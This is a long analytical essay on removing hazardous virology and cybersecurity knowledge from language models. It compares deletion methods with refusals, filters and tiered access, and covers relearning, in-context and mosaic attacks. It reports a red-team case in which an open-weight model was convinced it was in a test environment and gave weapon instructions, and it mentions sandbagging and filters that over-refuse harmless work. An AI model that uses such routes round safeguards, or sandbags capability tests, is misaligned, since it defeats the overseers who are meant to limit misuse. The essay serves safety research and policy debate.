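Broad averages understate the damage REX does in some subjects. In the biology experiments, it lowered the MMLU score by four to six points before fine-tuning. Ten biology and health subjects, which make up 15% of the questions, accounted for 57% to 75% of that loss.

| MMLU subjects | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and health, original | 86.9% | 88.7% | 81.5% |
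| Biology and health, after REX | 66.9% | 68.2% | 59.8% |
| All others, original | 81.7% | 84.4% | 73.1% |
| All others, after REX | 79.0% | 83.2% | 70.3% |

A loss of about 20 points would matter a lot to a medical student or a hospital. The cybersecurity version caused a similar loss in computer science, where Qwen3.5 fell from 81.8% to 58.5%. Fine-tuning the full model before deleting the copies recovered only part of the loss, about 6 to 9 points in biology and health.

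RMU alone did much less damage to Intern-S2, which still scored 85.8% in biology and health. Jin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that RMU only hides the answers to the hazardous questions, while deletion also removes the knowledge around them. If they are right, some of REX's resistance to fine-tuning comes from the loss of ordinary biology knowledge, and a more selective version might be easier to reverse. Vetted users of the full model lose less capability. After fine-tuning, the full model scored 2.3 to 6.0 points lower on WMDP than the original model with the same training.

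## What a model can still do after the deletion

Suppose a developer goes further than REX did and produces a model whose weights contain no more virology than those of an oracle, a model that never trained on the subject. If a user pastes a virology paper into the prompt, the treated model can still read it and reason about what it reports. The developer may also have kept an untreated copy with all the virology intact. A relearning test won't reveal either problem, because it only measures what remains in the treated model's weights.

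### Putting the knowledge back in the prompt

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that even perfect deletion can't keep a model from using forbidden knowledge, because language models are capable of in-context learning: they can pick up a new task from a description in the prompt without any change to their weights.

The paper illustrates this with animals. A model knows six basic features: ears, eyes, a tail, being big, being striped and galloping. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A big, striped cat is a tiger, and a big, striped animal that gallops is a zebra. If the developer deletes the concept of a tiger, the model still has to know what "big" and "striped" mean, or it would lose the concept of a zebra too. A user can then describe a big, striped cat by another name, and the model can reason about tigers again.

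Write M for the original model, M̂ for the model after deletion and x for a question about the deleted subject. The claim is that for some prompt,

M̂(prompt + x) ≈ M(x)

so the treated model answers roughly as the original would have. An oracle has the same weakness, and no deletion can do better than an oracle. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that a developer will need to filter content however good the deletion is.

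The principle is right, but the examples make the attack look easier than it usually is. Defining a tiger takes one sentence, and whoever writes it already knows what a tiger is. In the other example, the developer removes every use of the word "bomb" from the training data but leaves the chemistry, so a user can describe the substance and get a recipe, but a competent developer would remove more than the word. Virology is harder to supply than a definition because it consists of thousands of experimental results, and a user who can supply the right ones has already done part of the work.

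### The same test with the book open

O'Brien and colleagues measured how much supplied text helps a model whose training data they had filtered. They took 1,000 abstracts from the hazardous biology papers behind WMDP and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions about them. Each question had to be one that an expert could answer without the abstract, and that a non-expert would find hard without it but trivial with it. They tested the models closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with the abstract in the prompt.

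Filtering removed the facts from the models but left their ability to use those facts almost intact. The filtered models did little better than guessing on closed-book questions. On open-book questions, where the prompt supplied the facts, they came close to the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues note that they didn't quite match it, perhaps because the best answers draw on both the prompt and the weights.

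The test made the attacker's job very easy because the prompt always contained the right abstract and nothing misleading. Anyone who can find that abstract can also read the answer in it. In a real project, an attacker would have to choose among hundreds of papers, some of them wrong, and combine their findings. But the tested models had 6.9 billion parameters and no training to follow instructions. A current model with a search tool is much better at finding and combining papers, so the result probably understates how much supplied text can help a capable model.

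Adding circuit breakers to the filtered models largely solved the problem. Circuit breakers act on any text about the forbidden subject, whether the facts come from the weights or the prompt, so suppression works here where removal can't. But every defence failed when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstracts, and someone who downloads an open-weight model can do both.

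A company that hosts its model can filter everything that enters the prompt, including search results. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could also keep dual-use papers in a database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. A vaccine laboratory would then get help with virology from the same filtered model that everyone else uses, and the provider would not need a separate module or a second training run.

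### Working it out again

A model might also reconstruct the missing knowledge from what it still knows. Barez and colleagues want tests of unlearning to check for this, for example by testing whether a model can rebuild a security exploit from basic programming concepts. They also warn that a model that has lost one route to a dangerous chemical might find another using different starting materials. They support these concerns with arguments rather than experimental results, but the concerns are plausible for any model that reasons well.

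How much deleted knowledge a model can reconstruct must depend on the subject. Much of virology consists of experimental findings, such as which mutations appeared when bird flu spread between mammals, and a model with only general biology could at best narrow down the candidates. Chemistry is easier to reconstruct because it has more rules that carry over from one molecule to the next. Software is easier still, because a model that can run code can test an idea and, if it fails, try another within seconds. Better reasoning will therefore probably weaken deletion sooner in cybersecurity than in virology.

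Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues responded to this objection in an online discussion of GRAM. If someone fed a model huge amounts of virology so that it could derive instructions for a weapon, they wrote, the developer of a closed model could monitor that material and flag it before the model answered. The attack also takes more computation than asking a model that already knows the subject. The virology text in their main test would fill a million-token prompt about 40 times.

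That is a good answer when someone needs the whole field, but a weaker one when they need a single technique, since one paper may be only ten thousand tokens long. It also covers only knowledge that arrives in the prompt. If a model reasons from general biology to something dangerous, there is no suspicious document to detect, so a monitor has to recognise the danger in the reasoning or the final answer. The developer is then relying on suppression again, although a jailbreak now has to keep working through a long derivation instead of a single reply.

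### Skills that serve both attack and defence

Sometimes a model can do harm using only what the developer deliberately kept, without reconstructing anything that was deleted. This problem, called entanglement, is the hardest objection to answer. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which come from many pieces of knowledge working together, often across several fields. A model that can plan the synthesis of a new medicine has most of the general chemistry it would need to plan the synthesis of a poison. Deleting the names and recipes of known poisons would make planning a poison harder, but the developer can't delete the general chemistry without also removing the model's ability to plan the synthesis of medicines.

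Harmful and legitimate knowledge are even harder to separate in cybersecurity. To repair a flaw in a program, an engineer has to find it, work out how an attacker could trigger it, and often write code that triggers it to confirm that the repair works. An attacker takes nearly all the same steps. The difference is whose computer it is and whether they have permission, and a developer can't delete either of those from the weights.

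The published results on deletable modules provide little evidence about what a model can still do after a deletion. Roland and colleagues built their cybersecurity module from research papers. The core of the model, which stays in every version, learned to program from a large collection of ordinary code. Deleting the module therefore removed much of what the model had learned from the security literature but left the programming skill that an attacker would use.

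Hugging Face's security team found that filters have the same problem. Shumailov and colleagues also mention mosaic attacks, in which someone splits a harmful request into innocent-looking questions and combines the answers. Removal helps only if some of those answers require specialist knowledge that the model no longer has. A hosted filter can do better if the provider looks at all the questions from one account.

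### Attackers with more than the tests allowed

O'Brien and colleagues aim for tamper-resistance, not tamper-robustness. They don't expect a filtered model to withstand fine-tuning on unlimited good data, but they hope it will resist people who have little of it. They estimate that collecting good data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. That would deter most individuals, but a government laboratory could easily afford it. They add that researchers don't understand well how the effort put into a truly dangerous dataset relates to what a model learns from it.

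Restoring a capability may also take less work per attacker than these figures suggest, because only one person has to do it. Someone who restores virology to an open-weight model can upload the result for everyone else to download, as thousands of people already do with models stripped of their refusals. The risk from a published model then depends on whether anybody with the data and the skill also wants to share the result. People who can restore dangerous virology are presumably much rarer than people who can remove refusals, and more of them could lose their careers over it.

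An attacker can also ignore the treated model and start from a different one. If an equally capable open-weight model still has its virology knowledge, making that knowledge hard to restore in the filtered model protects nobody. Deletion in one model therefore helps most when other developers do the same, or when the model is much more capable than anything else an attacker could download.

None of this favours suppression over removal, since refusal training and filters give even less protection once an attacker has the weights.

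### The developer's own full version

A developer that uses GRAM or REX can keep a full version of the model for vetted users, but somebody could steal that version or give the wrong people access to it.

Under suppression, every copy of the weights still contains the capability, so a thief can take any of them. With deletable modules, a thief has to take a copy that still has the module, which is a real improvement. However, the modules are small, and each one in the 800-million-parameter model had only 49.2 million parameters, or about 100 megabytes at two bytes each. Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the dual-use modules and publish the rest of the model. Anyone could then download the rest legally, and a thief would need only the missing 100 megabytes to restore the capability completely, with no fine-tuning. A module for a frontier model would be much larger,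 but still a fraction of the whole.

To filter out virology, a developer has to identify the hazardous documents, which gives it a sorted collection worth stealing even if it never builds a full version of the model. An attacker trying to make the filtered model relearn virology lacks such a collection. The developer could delete it after training, but then it couldn't easily teach the material to a version for vaccine researchers.

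Mistakes may be more likely than theft, and a safeguard can stay off for months without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access. Anthropic acknowledged that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of those vendors.

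After discovering the problem, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately attacked the model. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the deliberate attacks, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk. It also says the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems exist that it doesn't know about.

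In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors got a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, running without classifiers that block biological requests. Nobody took any model weights, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

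These were failures of filters, but a module that a developer can switch on and off depends on the same kind of setting. A wrong value would restore the public version's knowledge of virology, and its answers would still look normal. Deleting the module's weights from every server that handles ordinary traffic is safer, because no setting there could then restore them. Deleting them wouldn't have protected everyone on the contractor platforms, though, because people who test a model's safeguards against biological misuse may need a version that has the knowledge.

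Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls the company is building to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. The company has also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices. A developer that offered vetted users a full version of its model would need similar rules for every laboratory that used it.

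### Dangers that nobody named before training

A developer can filter out or isolate only the subjects it names before training. If someone discovers a new kind of misuse a year later, the developer has to train another model or fall back on unlearning. Barez and colleagues expect that specifying what to unlearn will take several rounds, as people discover new ways a harmful capability can appear. With current methods, each round damages the model further.

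Suppression, like deletion, requires the developer to foresee harmful uses. Shumailov and colleagues make this point about training a model to treat some knowledge as off limits. The developer of a hosted model can correct an oversight by updating the filter, but neither approach allows a correction once people have downloaded an open-weight model.

One advantage of removal is that a developer who leaves out most of virology also leaves out the knowledge behind virological dangers that nobody has thought of yet, whereas a classifier trained on known threats might miss them. But removal protects only against dangers that depend on the deleted knowledge, and deleting more also removes more useful biology.

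### Recognising a danger without understanding it

A model that knows no virology might fail to notice when a user is doing something dangerous with a virus. Two studies of toxic and harmful text proposed that models sometimes need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues, who discuss both studies, doubt that this holds for precise scientific facts. Rathi and Radford trained token-filtered models to refuse medical questions, and their results give this doubt some support.

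Those questions were openly about medicine. A harder test would be a laboratory protocol in which the user has replaced the virus's name with a code and asks only why step six keeps failing. An expert might recognise the virus from the procedure. A model with virology removed probably wouldn't, yet the open-book test suggests it could still give useful advice based on the protocol's text. A company can reduce this risk by running the model alongside a classifier trained on virology, but people who run an open-weight model have no reason to add one.

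Shumailov and colleagues observe that when a model refuses to give a particular recipe, a malicious user learns that the recipe is worth looking for. A vague or wrong answer from a model that lacks the knowledge reveals much less.

### What defenders lose

Barez and colleagues warn that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to spot them or to avoid them in new situations. This could affect people who never ask about security. Claude now writes a large majority of the code that goes into Anthropic's products and systems, according to The Next Web. If a model that writes that much code couldn't recognize a common flaw, it could introduce the flaw into thousands of programs, and attackers could find it using models that can recognize it.

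Defenders would also have a weaker fallback. The open-weight model that Hugging Face's security team fell back on was useful because its security knowledge was still in its weights. If its developer had deleted that knowledge, the team could have pasted in manuals and reports of earlier attacks, and the open-book results suggest that this would have helped. But they would have had to work out which documents they needed while the intruder was becoming harder to trace.

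Deletion probably hinders defenders less in virology than in cybersecurity. Relatively few laboratories need a model's help with dangerous viruses, and a developer can check who they are before giving them a full version. Almost every organisation with a computer network needs to defend it, and many won't know they need a model with full security knowledge until somebody breaks in.

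## Combining removal with other safeguards

Engineers use the term defence in depth for combining several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. For example, an input filter can block virology papers that a user pastes into the prompt of a model that never learned virology. If a thief copies the weights without the filter, the missing virology still slows the thief down. Anthropic and OpenAI both use this approach, but nearly every layer they describe publicly suppresses capabilities instead of removing them.

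### What the laboratories describe

A system card describes a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists the protections against people who want help with known chemical and biological weapons. Classifiers check traffic as it arrives, and only approved users get exemptions. Anthropic also pays people who report jailbreaks, investigates misuse, stays ready to respond quickly to new attacks and guards the weights against theft. It listed much the same protections in May 2025, so the basic design has changed little while the models have improved a great deal.

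The card gives much less detail about the training data. Anthropic used "several data cleaning and filtering methods" on the text, but the card doesn't name biology or any other dangerous subject. Those methods left plenty of virology in the data, since Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a multiple-choice virology test with images, on which experts averaged 0.22.

Capability removal isn't among Anthropic's published plans. The October 2026 goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* include better security, automated investigation of attacks and closer monitoring of the company's own AI development. The public version has redactions, so Anthropic could have a removal project that outsiders don't know about.

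OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, added protections against misuse, and uses monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. It also monitors the model's chain of thought, the working the model writes before an answer, but says it needs methods of checking a model that go beyond reading that text. In a summary of the training data for European regulators, OpenAI describes the training text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety", but does not name any subject that was filtered out.

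Google DeepMind has developed probes that check Gemini's activations for attack requests. Google also says it filters harmful content from its training data, but it hasn't given details. Data filtering is therefore the only safeguard at any of the three companies that might remove a capability, and outsiders can't tell whether it does.

### The arithmetic of layers

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth. If safeguard i misses a share mᵢ of attempts, and the safeguards fail independently, the share that gets past all of them is

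m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

If their failures are independent, three safeguards that each miss 10% of cases would together miss 0.1%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same calculation to ten safeguards that each fail a tenth of the time. If all ten must fail for a disaster to happen, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. Figures like this are unreliable because they depend completely on the assumption of independence.

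Suppose instead that 5% of attempts defeat all three safeguards for a shared reason, and that each safeguard independently misses 10% of the rest. The share that gets through is now

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.051

or about 5.1%. Each safeguard alone misses 14.5% of attempts instead of 10%, which a tester might hardly notice, but together they let through about fifty times as much as before. Improving all three so that they miss only 1% of the remaining attempts would lower the total from 5.1% to 5.0%. Reducing the shared weakness from 5% of attempts to 1% would lower it to 1.1%.

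Even 5.1% is too optimistic if an attacker learns the shared weakness. The calculation assumes random attempts, but an attacker who finds a method that works will use it every time.

### Do safeguards fail together?

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) tested seven safeguard layers around a single open-weight model: two filters on the surface of the text, a safety classifier, a prefix that primed the model to refuse, a check for answers that change when the prompt changes slightly, and two probes. The correlation φ between two layers' failures, which is 0 when they fail independently, was positive in all 15 pairs the researchers could measure, ranging from 0.30 to 0.75.

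These are large correlations. If two layers have the same miss rate m, the chance that both miss an attack is

m² + φm(1 − m)

If two layers of safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are independent, both will miss 1% of attacks. A correlation (φ) of 0.30 between their misses raises that to 3.7%, and a correlation of 0.75 raises it to nearly 7.8%.

Almost all the correlation disappeared when the researchers compared only attacks of similar difficulty. This suggests that the layers mostly didn't share particular flaws, and that some attacks were good enough to beat nearly any defence. The finding is useful for designing a layer but gives little reassurance to a company running one, since attackers keep using the attacks that work. One pair of layers stayed correlated, but which pair depended on how the researchers labelled the results, and they concluded that they couldn't identify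 the cause.

None of the seven layers removed a capability, so the experiment can't show whether removal would fail on the same attacks. There are good reasons to expect that it often wouldn't, because removal doesn't depend on detecting anything while the model runs. Refusal training, filters and probes all have to detect a harmful request, so a disguise that gets past one may well get past the others. The table shows how each safeguard would probably fare, based on separate experiments on each.

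| What goes wrong | Refusal training | Filters | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user disguises a request | Often fails | Often fail | Holds |
| A user supplies the missing papers | May hold | May hold | Fails |
| Nobody foresaw the danger | Usually fails | Usually fail | Fails unless a broad deletion happened to cover it |
| An attacker fine-tunes a copy of the weights | Fails within minutes | Don't apply | Slows the attacker |
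| Staff switch off a safeguard by mistake | Holds | Fail | Holds if the knowledge isn't on the server |

Removal therefore adds most against disguised requests and stolen weights, where refusal training and filters both fail, and least against dangers nobody foresaw. A developer would probably use one list of dangers to write the rules for its filters, choose the prompts for refusal training and label documents for deletion. It might also use the same classifier to sort its training data and check live traffic. If that classifier doesn't recognise virology in Indonesian, Indonesian virology papers stay in the training set and answers on the subject get past the filter. Having different people and models prepare the labels for each layer would reduce this problem, at some expense.

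Similar models can also make similar mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI coding agents using 23 models wrote 48 versions of the same program, many of which shared failures. It also reports that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models like itself. This could matter for Anthropic's newest published filter, in which a small Claude model helps check a larger one, although training the small model for one narrow task may reduce the overlap in their mistakes.

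Ordinary mistakes can disable several safeguards at once. For eleven months, a wrong setting stopped both blocking and logging for Anthropic's contractors. That left only the vendors' vetting, and The Next Web reports that many vendors couldn't have screened out even an attacker with basic technical training.

Filters are also about to face better attacks. In October 2026 Anthropic reported on an automated system for attacking its biological weapons classifiers. The system tried eight questions against three generations of classifier, and in all 24 combinations it matched or beat the best attack that people had submitted for a reward. It took one or two days, while people had had weeks or months. If outsiders build something comparable, every safeguard that relies on recognising harmful requests will come under more pressure at the same time. This strengthens the case for including removal,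 which doesn't rely on recognising them.

### Arguing that a model can't do it

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Most of the layers above support a safeguards argument, in which the developer accepts that the model could help with a weapon but argues that safeguards will prevent it. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model couldn't help enough to matter even without safeguards.

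According to an article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a model's capability limits how much it can help an attacker, while its guardrails restrict what it shares. In the article's pilot test, nearly a third of the answers to would-be terrorists gave meaningful help despite the guardrails. An inability argument concerns only the model's capability, so it doesn't depend on how often guardrails fail.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relies on safeguards to limit some risks and on the model's lack of ability to limit others. For known weapons, it assumes that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training, and it relies on safeguards to keep the risk "low, but still not negligible". For new kinds of weapon, it judges that the model can't yet replace the world-leading specialists a weapons team would need, because the model has few original ideas, has poor strategic judgement and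 tends to make mistakes that only an expert would catch.

Some of the evidence supports this. Biology experts who tried to plan attacks with the model rated its help at a median of 2 out of 4, and no expert has yet scored any model at the level of a world-leading specialist. But an exercise on crop disease was less reassuring. Five biologists, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered fungus. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and the best team of generalists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

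The argument has also become harder to make. In June, Anthropic called the same judgement about Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. By August the company had also changed the threshold. According to The Next Web, the threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" such attackers, and now covers those that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The inability argument might well have failed already under the old wording.

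This sort of inability comes from a lack of skill, so it ends when a better model arrives. Removal could make it last longer, because a developer could keep improving a model's reasoning while leaving out the virology. But the developer would need much more than a low WMDP score to make that case. It would have to identify what an attacker can't do without and show that the model lacks it. Testers would need a version with no refusal training, since a refusal can look like ignorance. Anthropic used such a version for much of its testing, though it still occasionally refused or underperformed. Testers would also have to rule out sandbagging, where a model does badly on purpose.

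The developer would then need to run a relearning test against an oracle, using as much data as a realistic attacker could collect, and an open-book test in which the model has search tools and the relevant papers. A closed model might not need the relearning test if the developer could show that its weights were safe from theft, but the argument would then depend partly on a safeguard again.

A safeguards argument can fail suddenly when someone finds a new jailbreak or changes a setting, so the developer has to keep checking it. An inability argument still holds when the filters are off or the weights have leaked, but it fails when attackers get better data or tools, or combine the model with another that has the missing knowledge.

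### A goal separate from alignment

In their February 2026 position paper, Siddiqui and colleagues argue that developers should pursue capability control as a goal in its own right. Developers now mostly treat it as part of alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values. But alignment depends on context. A question about poisons may be fine from a toxicology student but alarming from someone else, so attackers present harmful requests as educational. Capability control would set limits that apply in every context. For example, the model would never give anyone detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal.

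Some researchers group the methods into three layers: controlling the training data, changing the model's weights or activations, and restricting the finished system. Each suits a different problem. They consider controlling the training data the most robust defence for open-weight models. For a model that pieces dangerous knowledge together from harmless facts, they favour restricting the system. Such restrictions can sometimes give firm guarantees, for example by blocking an agent's access to a bank account regardless of the model's output.

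Siddiqui and colleagues argue that even a perfectly aligned model needs limits on its capabilities as a backstop, because people can mislead a model that judges by context. They accept that perfect removal is difficult, but they think it is worth making removed knowledge harder to recover, because most attackers have limited resources. This is their reply to the objection that knowledge is too interconnected to remove without damaging general reasoning.

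They also suspect that capability control, rather than alignment, causes most of the performance loss from safety training. As evidence, they point to models that refuse harmless requests. This is still a conjecture, and refusing too much is a different failure from getting worse at mathematics. Testing it would require an experiment that trains for capability control and alignment separately.

The case for hard limits seems strongest for a few capabilities that almost nobody needs. It is weaker for most of virology, where the same answer can help a vaccine laboratory or an attacker. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but don't resolve it. A company that gives vetted laboratories a fuller version of the model is still relying on context, but it judges the customer instead of the wording of the request.

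### When nobody can take the model back

The developer of a closed model can combine removal with every other safeguard and repair any of them later. Once the developer publishes the weights, the model's lack of a capability is the only safeguard that still works.

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a test by the security company Mindgard on Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Over about a week, Mindgard tampered with the model's instructions, convinced it that it was running in a safe test environment and got it to produce instructions for bombs and nerve agents. Mindgard reported the problem to Moonshot but had not heard back. Even if Moonshot had made a fix, it couldn't have applied it to the copies that people were already running.

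This became a public argument in July 2026, when Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models too early. The signatories admitted that developers can't control weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argued that open models lower costs, strengthen competition and let customers keep control of their data. They also said that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed systems creates single points of failure.

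Google and OpenAI soon signed too, leaving Anthropic the only frontier laboratory that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Closed-model companies have a commercial interest in restricting their open rivals. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, saw a risk of regulatory capture, meaning safety rules that protect the largest companies from competition.

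Three days after the letter, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He called instead for tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against large-scale copying of American models through their outputs, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

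Amodei disagreed with the letter about defence because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He thought tests should determine how dangerous open models are and whether developers can reduce the danger, and he named the modular training behind GRAM as a promising method. He did not say in his post what should happen to a model that fails. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls the statement ambiguous because the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so support for models without such abilities may soon cover few of the best open-weight models.

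### Removing the danger before release

In a Wall Street Journal op-ed, which the Hindustan Times republished as *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*, Judd Rosenblatt argues that America should build the world's most capable open-weight model and remove its dangerous capabilities before release. He proposes this as a way to have both openness and safety. Rosenblatt is the chief executive of AE Studio, which developed GRAM with Anthropic, so he has a stake in the proposal.

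Rosenblatt calls refusals "safety theater" because the knowledge stays in the weights. He wants one standard for all models, under which a dangerous capability must stay absent when testers attack the model. The government would guarantee to buy models that pass. He says another technique could replace GRAM.

The standard is good, and stricter than anything the companies now promise publicly. But the op-ed makes GRAM sound more ready than it is. Rosenblatt writes that models trained with it resisted retraining as if they had never learned the dangerous material, and that the resistance grew with model size. The largest of those models had only 5 billion parameters, and the design of the test exaggerated the effect of size. Rosenblatt acknowledges that nobody has used GRAM on a model with a trillion parameters.

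Nobody can jailbreak a model into revealing knowledge its weights don't contain, but an attacker can still supply documents containing that knowledge. The standard would therefore need to include open-book tests, in which the model is given such documents.

### Who decides, and what happens to everyone else's models

*Wrong Answer* (2026), a hostile blog post about the op-ed, asks who gets to define a dangerous capability. Its author accepts that bioweapons and nuclear weapons are obvious candidates but fears that the list would grow to include arguments about climate change, gender or the government. This worry is easier to understand because Rosenblatt mentions antisemitism, alongside bioweapons, as something GRAM can remove, and antisemitism concerns opinions more than the ability to build something.

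The objection also applies to filters and refusals, but it is more serious for removal because users can see a refusal, whereas they may never notice that knowledge is missing. Rosenblatt would let the creators of the government's test decide who passes and keep the test classified where necessary. Questions about weapons may have to stay secret, but the list of subjects could still be public, and developers could have a right to appeal.

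Earlier that summer, the American government had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for everyone because it saw no other way to comply in time. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, objected in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that there was no published threshold, technical finding or independent review. A secret decision to remove a subject from a model's knowledge would be open to the same criticism and harder to reverse.

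*Wrong Answer* also argues that removal would limit only American models, since rivals would keep the knowledge. Rosenblatt replies that if the best free models lack dangerous capabilities, the alternatives will lose their users. This may be true of ordinary developers, who want the best model and don't care about nerve agents, but it won't stop an attacker from choosing a model that still has the knowledge. Chinese open-weight models are already very capable. In September, Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, posed a major risk of cyberattacks, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. According to the same article, open models are only a few months behind closed ones.

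Rosenblatt makes a better argument when he writes that if rivals train their models on the outputs of American ones, they should copy a safe version. In distillation experiments by Lee and colleagues, a fresh model that copied a teacher without a capability learned little of that capability, which gives his argument some support. But if a rival also trains its model on the open web, the model can learn virology there. International rules might do more, and Amodei thinks that China could agree to limited cooperation because biological weapons threaten it too.

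Removing a capability from a model that is well ahead of the rest could still delay attackers, though at the current pace the next open model would catch up within months. The delay could be useful if vaccine makers or software maintainers used the time to prepare.

### The full version for vetted users

Tiered access gives the public a restricted version of a model and gives vetted users a fuller one. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for approved people and organisations, including biologists who pass Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers first, and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

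Fable and the version for vetted biologists have identical weights, so anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards is using the same model as the biologists. If Anthropic instead put the capability in a module and deleted it from the public version, that version would have nothing comparable to unlock. But the company would have to test and run two different models, and it could no longer give a customer full access just by changing a setting.

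Vetted access can do a lot of good. Krikorian reports that the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in a single release with early access to Mythos Preview. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 bugs across 281 open-source projects, but the projects had patched only 97 of them. Many maintainers lack people to make repairs, and access to a better model wouldn't solve that.

The filters wrongly block some requests from users outside the programme. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters, so they still block some harmless work. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reports that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users of the earlier Fable 5 to a weaker model. Customers also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, which may be unacceptable to a hospital or a law firm. If Anthropic removed the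 knowledge instead, it might be able to loosen the filters, but users outside the programme would get worse answers in biology.

Vetting favours people with an institution behind them. A virologist at a large university can prove who they are more easily than one at a small laboratory in a poor country, or than a volunteer who maintains software. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. A state-backed team may pass an identity check more easily than an honest amateur.

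Some researchers want tiered access for open-weight models too. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers should use a risk assessment to decide how openly to release a model, and CFG suggests that some weights might in future be available only to verified users. That is riskier than vetted access to a hosted model, because a company can close an account but can't take back downloaded weights. It would be safer to publish the version without the dangerous knowledge and keep the full one on the developer's own servers, where filters and logs still work. A vaccine laboratory could then use the full version without holding a copy that somebody might steal.
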